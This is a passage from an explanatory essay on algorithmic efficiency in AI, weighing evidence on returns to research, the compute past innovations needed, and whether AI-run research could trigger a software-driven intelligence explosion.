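Other fields show that efficiency gains can continue for years, but can also run out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cite a survey of many kinds of algorithms. On problems with large datasets, about a quarter of the algorithm families surveyed took less than a year on average to double in efficiency, another quarter took one to three years, and close to half barely improved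 over several decades.

Byrnes thinks language models are closer to running out of efficiency gains. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a different paradigm. His main evidence is his low estimate of the gains from learning algorithms since the transformer.

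His case is strongest for faster code. He guesses that engineers might speed up a careless first version of a training program by 20x, and a later version that already has the easy improvements by 3x. After that they meet hard limits, since a chip cannot run at more than 100 percent of its peak speed and a stored number cannot take up less than one bit.

A ceiling for current designs does not limit designs that nobody has tried, and Byrnes accepts this weakness in the argument. He expects a future kind of AI to replace language models and improve very suddenly, so he is not forecasting slow progress in AI as a whole. He also calls the history of language models weak evidence on the general question.

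A third view is that larger training budgets make new improvements available. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a laboratory limited to small experiments would discard it. Anson Ho's post for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas do the reverse, looking good in small runs and failing in large ones.

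Tillman develops this view in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms. He pictures a separate pool of possible improvements at each level of compute. Each pool becomes available when training runs reach that level, and researchers gradually exhaust it. More compute also makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly overlook the difference.

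Progress at fixed compute could be faster or slower than the usual estimates imply, but if the future resembles the past, it should be slower. Using the earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, Tillman compares an efficiency gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155x if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the 155x comes from the switch to transformers.

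But if every level of compute has its own pool of methods to find, past pools are a poor guide to the next one. A developer who froze compute at 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that do not work at today's 10^27. Someone who holds the third view could therefore reasonably raise their estimate of progress at fixed compute.

Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to doubt the slower estimate. Researchers may have found mostly methods that suit large runs because they expected budgets to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

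The three views can give very different totals from similar starting points. In this invented example, a developer releases one generation of models a year.

| Assumption | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Every generation adds a new 2x gain | 32x | 1,024x |
| The first gain is 2x, and each later logarithm is 80% of the last | 10x | 22x |
| Gains double with every tenfold rise in compute, and budgets grow fourfold per generation | 8x | 65x |
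| Gains double with every tenfold rise in compute, and budgets stay fixed | 1x | 1x |

### How much compute past inventions needed

If improvements depend on large budgets, past inventions should have taken a lot of compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the researchers used.

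About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed negligible compute because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so the researchers could check the result without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which splits the data structures used to train a model across a cluster, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

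The transformer has the largest known scale-dependent gain, but its inventors needed only a modest amount of compute to discover it. They used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the models in their paper, on a single machine with eight chips. Most of the benefit appeared later. By contrast, Byrnes suggests that the correction of Kaplan's scaling rule came late partly because finding the error required many large training runs.

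Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count only partly supports that conclusion, because it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments, and it often leaves out later work showing that a method still helped at large scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

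Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute required has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the typical innovation in this group will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a compute limit that would have blocked few past innovations could block many new ones.

### Returns to research

How hard improvements are to find matters as much as how large they are. Eth and Davidson measure this difficulty with a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here includes data and training methods as well as programs.

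When r is 1, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. A research workforce that triples every year can therefore keep efficiency tripling every year. If the workforce stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, because researchers have to match all the work done before. Steady exponential progress usually requires a growing research effort.

AI systems that do the research could supply that growth without new chips, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Eth and Davidson start with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month, and assume that two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

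- If the next doublings take 6 and then 18 papers, they last 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress slows down.
- If they take 3 and then 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Progress accelerates, and the intervals add up to no more than 8 months however many doublings follow.

The threshold between the two outcomes is r = 1. In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The next table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of 1,024x, would take if the first took one month.

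| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Physical limits would eventually reduce r and end any such acceleration. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all the research.

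Their evidence for the present value of r comes mostly from outside language models. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

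The image-recognition estimate uses the number of researchers to represent research effort, although their quality and resources may have changed. It also measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a set of chips can run depends on how much compute each one uses. Eth and Davidson raise the range to about 1 to 4 to allow for post-training and new abilities, then cut it to 0.5 to 2 because researchers would have to work with fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

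Past software progress happened while training compute was growing, so some of the apparent return on research may have come from larger training runs. Forethought's essay on data says that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could stop a software-driven acceleration. If r fell from 1.4 to 0.7, ten doublings in the table would take 4.5 years instead of 4.8 months.

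In a post for Epoch AI, Ho points to an error in the other direction. He argues that some estimates of r assume software improves only 3x a year, while he thinks the rate is closer to 10x. For the same growth in research effort, using 10x would roughly double r, since ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. After weighing this against the dependence on training compute, he considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

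The time needed to train each new model would also limit the pace of progress if runs took several months, even if AI researchers had new ideas every day. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a 30x gain, for example, developers could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

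### Whether AI-run research has changed the pace

Cunningham and colleagues turned the threshold into something companies could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past models that multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, raises the score by 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1.

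Under these assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent. It comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

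The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's own estimates and covers only part of research work. The respondents were also describing their use of Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Correcting for these problems would probably move the estimate further below the threshold.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. If software improves 10x a year instead of 3x, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. With the 2.1x a year that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, it rises to about 23 percent. The calculation therefore does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to rise as models improve.

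Other evidence shows AI doing more of the research. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows that the company values the models' work, but usage is an input to research, and the published figures do not measure how much it sped up algorithmic progress.

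In an experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun, METR measured how much AI agents sped up the training program and how much the agents cost. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, based on interviews with them, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents' did. The agents' gains thus behaved like the shrinking series. However, the published curve comes from a single run, and a better model might find improvements that this one missed.

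The speedrun also suits AI, because an agent can test an idea in minutes and get a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making code run faster, and less with new architectures, whose value may appear only in large runs. Faster code can yield only limited gains, so automated research could bring a short burst of progress before the harder problems slow it down.

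Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration so far, which does not rule out a smaller one.
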